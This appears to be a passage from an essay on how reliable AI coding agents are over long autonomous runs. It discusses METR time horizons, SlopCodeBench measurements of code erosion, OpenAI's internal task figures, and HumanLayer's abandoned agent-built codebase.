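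Running the agent again helps less than you would expect from its average success rate. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed group, it would solve 62.5% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, compared with 87.5% if every task had an independent 50% chance on each attempt.

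Work that nobody checks needs a much higher success rate. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Its curve can give a rough idea, though. Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long:

| Success rate needed | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
| 90% | About 3 hours |
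| 99% | About 12 minutes |

In this example, an agent that completes a week's work in half of its attempts is dependable only for very small jobs. But if the horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the curve kept its shape, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours in a little over two years.

Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, thinks the last gains in reliability will be much harder than this suggests. In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), he points out that going from 90% to 99% reliability sounds like a 9% improvement but means cutting failures tenfold. He thinks that step is as hard as reaching 90%, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is just as hard again.

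The arithmetic is right, and as the recovery formula showed, the difference matters most on long jobs.

It is less clear that this amounts to a wall, because on the example curve each tenfold cut in failures takes about 14 months, whether it starts from 90% or 99% reliability. That fits Gorman's claim that each cut is as hard as the last, but it also means that progress continues at a steady pace. The trend could slow down, and nobody has measured it at such high reliability.

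Gorman argues that catching the last few errors gets more and more expensive, so at some point it is cheaper to accept shorter runs than to pay for better checks. This would be true even if there were no hard limit on what agents could do. Gorman suspects that the best balance still involves a person. Better models would make longer runs worthwhile, but the right length also depends on what a mistake would cost. A developer might leave an agent alone for days on an experiment but review every change to the hotel's payment system.

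### Long runs that have worked

Agents already complete some long runs alone when people prepare the job well. In METR's tasks, for example, nobody helps the agent once it starts, but people have written self-contained instructions beforehand and a program can check the result.

The agents in *3D GameDev Arena* also kept to their goal for hours without a user, but they had detailed specifications to follow. In these cases, people did much of their own work before the run began.

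OpenAI has published figures from its own research, where the tasks are less tidy. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

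Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures that OpenAI released in November. Agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of the complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model. Watching a training run is an obvious job for an unattended agent, but difficult engineering work evidently still needs more supervision.

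If those hours are human time, the agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is probably two to three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's newest tasks.

The gap looks even wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with predictions based on METR's trend. Faisal puts Naam's 80% horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, while the predictions were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

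Those predictions are scores on a separate index of AI capability converted into task lengths, not METR's own measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests fail however short they are, because the agent lacks access to something or the request makes no sense. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% of requests fail this way, even an agent that never makes a mistake can only just reach 80%, so its 80% horizon is almost useless as a measure of its skill.

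Naam's comparison is therefore weak evidence that the models are bad at long tasks. It is better evidence about unattended work, because a missing password stops a run no matter how capable the model is.

### SlopCodeBench

METR's tasks are separate, so nobody has to build on the agent's code afterwards. On a real project, the agent may have to work with its earlier design decisions for months. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this.

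The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 stages. One problem asks for a tool that searches code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or simple patterns.
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by the structure of the code.
4. Add rules for choosing matches and fixing them automatically.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

The agent doesn't see later requirements in advance, so if it builds its first version around Python alone, it may have to rewrite much of the program at the second and fifth stages. Each stage begins in a fresh session, with only the new requirements and the agent's existing code. The instructions describe what the program should do but leave its internal design to the agent, and the agent can't see the tests.

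The researchers tested 15 models on Python versions of the problems, each in its developer's own harness where one existed. These are the results for seven of them:

| Model | Stages passing every test | Stages passing the core tests | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 57.7% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 65.8% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 56.1% | 0.73 |
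| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 |

The other eight were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Spark, GPT-5.4 Mini, Composer 2, GLM 5.1, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7. Each passed every test at between 2.0% and 10.7% of the stages. No agent got through a whole problem without failing a test.

Passing every test is a strict standard because the tests from earlier stages still count, so one missed detail at the second stage can make an agent fail every later stage. The core tests cover only behaviour that the instructions state or show, and the better agents passed those at about two-thirds of the stages.

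Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a 100-line function with a complexity of 20 has a weight of 200. Ten 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4, have a combined weight of 200. A program made up of these eleven functions would have an erosion of 0.5.

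The researchers also measured verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with almost identical code for each of seven options. From the first stage to the last, the average cost of a stage more than doubled, and the share of stages passing the core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%.

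Messy code may not explain all of that fall, because the later requirements could also be harder. Researchers could test this directly by giving agents the same late requirements with clean code to build on.

Code written by people was less eroded and less verbose. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34, compared with 0.68 for the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19, compared with 0.44. The agents' code also eroded about five times as fast, but that comparison is less fair because the agents' programs were small and new, so one clumsy feature could change the average far more than in a large, established project. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects.

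Better instructions improved code quality but not correctness. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, the erosion in its code fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The share of stages passing every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, the code started out cleaner but still deteriorated.

These results only partly support the idea that newer models make fewer errors. Erosion fell steadily across the four GPT models in the table but rose slightly across the three Claude Opus models. Better models don't necessarily write code that is easier to extend.

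The 14.8% record no longer reflects what the best agents can do. Dex Horthy, founder of the developer-tools company HumanLayer, ran newer models on six of the problems. Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* gives the results from September 2026. Fable and Sol each passed every test at 10 of the 30 stages, and two runs of Kimi K3 did so at eight and seven stages.

The six problems may have been easier than average, and a score of 10 out of 30 is consistent with a true rate between about 19% and 51%. Horthy acknowledges that the test was too small to settle much. The results suggest that scores have improved, but every model still accumulated defects as the problems went on.

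### HumanLayer's abandoned codebase

HumanLayer had a similar experience with its own software. For three or four months, the team let agents build it with little supervision and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether the agents would recover.

The agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code, including a very complicated system of four programs that communicated in several different ways. HumanLayer eventually archived all of it. Horthy attributes the problem to agents imitating the code they find in a project, so that one bad decision becomes a model for the next.

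Horthy has a commercial interest in this conclusion. HumanLayer sells software that helps teams use agents on large projects while keeping control of the design, and the article also promotes Horthy's conference talk. But the story doesn't make the company look good, and Horthy agrees that agents are excellent at well-defined jobs such as debugging and writing tests.

The experiment was harsher than normal use because a careful developer would have removed some of the bad code. It also covered only one project, with no comparison. Still, it shows that a lightly supervised project can fail through poor design even when the agents are good at individual tasks. The imitation Horthy describes would explain why better prompts slowed the decay so little in SlopCodeBench, where each new session began by reading the old code.

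### Are people's tasks growing just as fast?

If agents make fewer errors, people may give them longer tasks. On METR's curve, the success rate depends only on the ratio of task length (*L*) to the agent's horizon (*H*), so if both triple, the agent fails as often as before.

The jobs people give agents seem to be getting longer quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied Codex users in the first half of 2026 and estimated which requests would take an experienced person more than eight hours. The share of individual users who had made at least one such request rose nearly tenfold.

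A much smaller increase in typical task length can cause a tenfold rise in the share of tasks above eight hours. Suppose each doubling of length makes tasks a quarter as common. Making every request 3.2 times as long would then raise that share tenfold. At METR's current rate, the horizon also grows about 3.2 times in six months, so the longer requests would cancel the whole improvement.

The real effect could be smaller, because people who use Codex more often have more chances to make one very large request, and the number of users grew more than fivefold over the same period. Even so, the claim that tasks grow too slowly to cancel the gains is the least certain part of the argument. Growth in tasks would help to explain why rates of interruption and pushback in *SWE-chat* stayed about level through most of 2026 while the models improved.

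The rate of intervention per task can stay steady even as agents improve, though. If an agent once needed a correction on every one-hour task and now needs one on every ten-hour task, the rate hasn't changed, but the developer gets ten times as much work done for each correction.

Interventions that involve deciding what to build or judging whether a result is good will probably be needed for longer. METR's November update included a few tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

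Even there, the models are improving. METR now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. A year earlier, it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".
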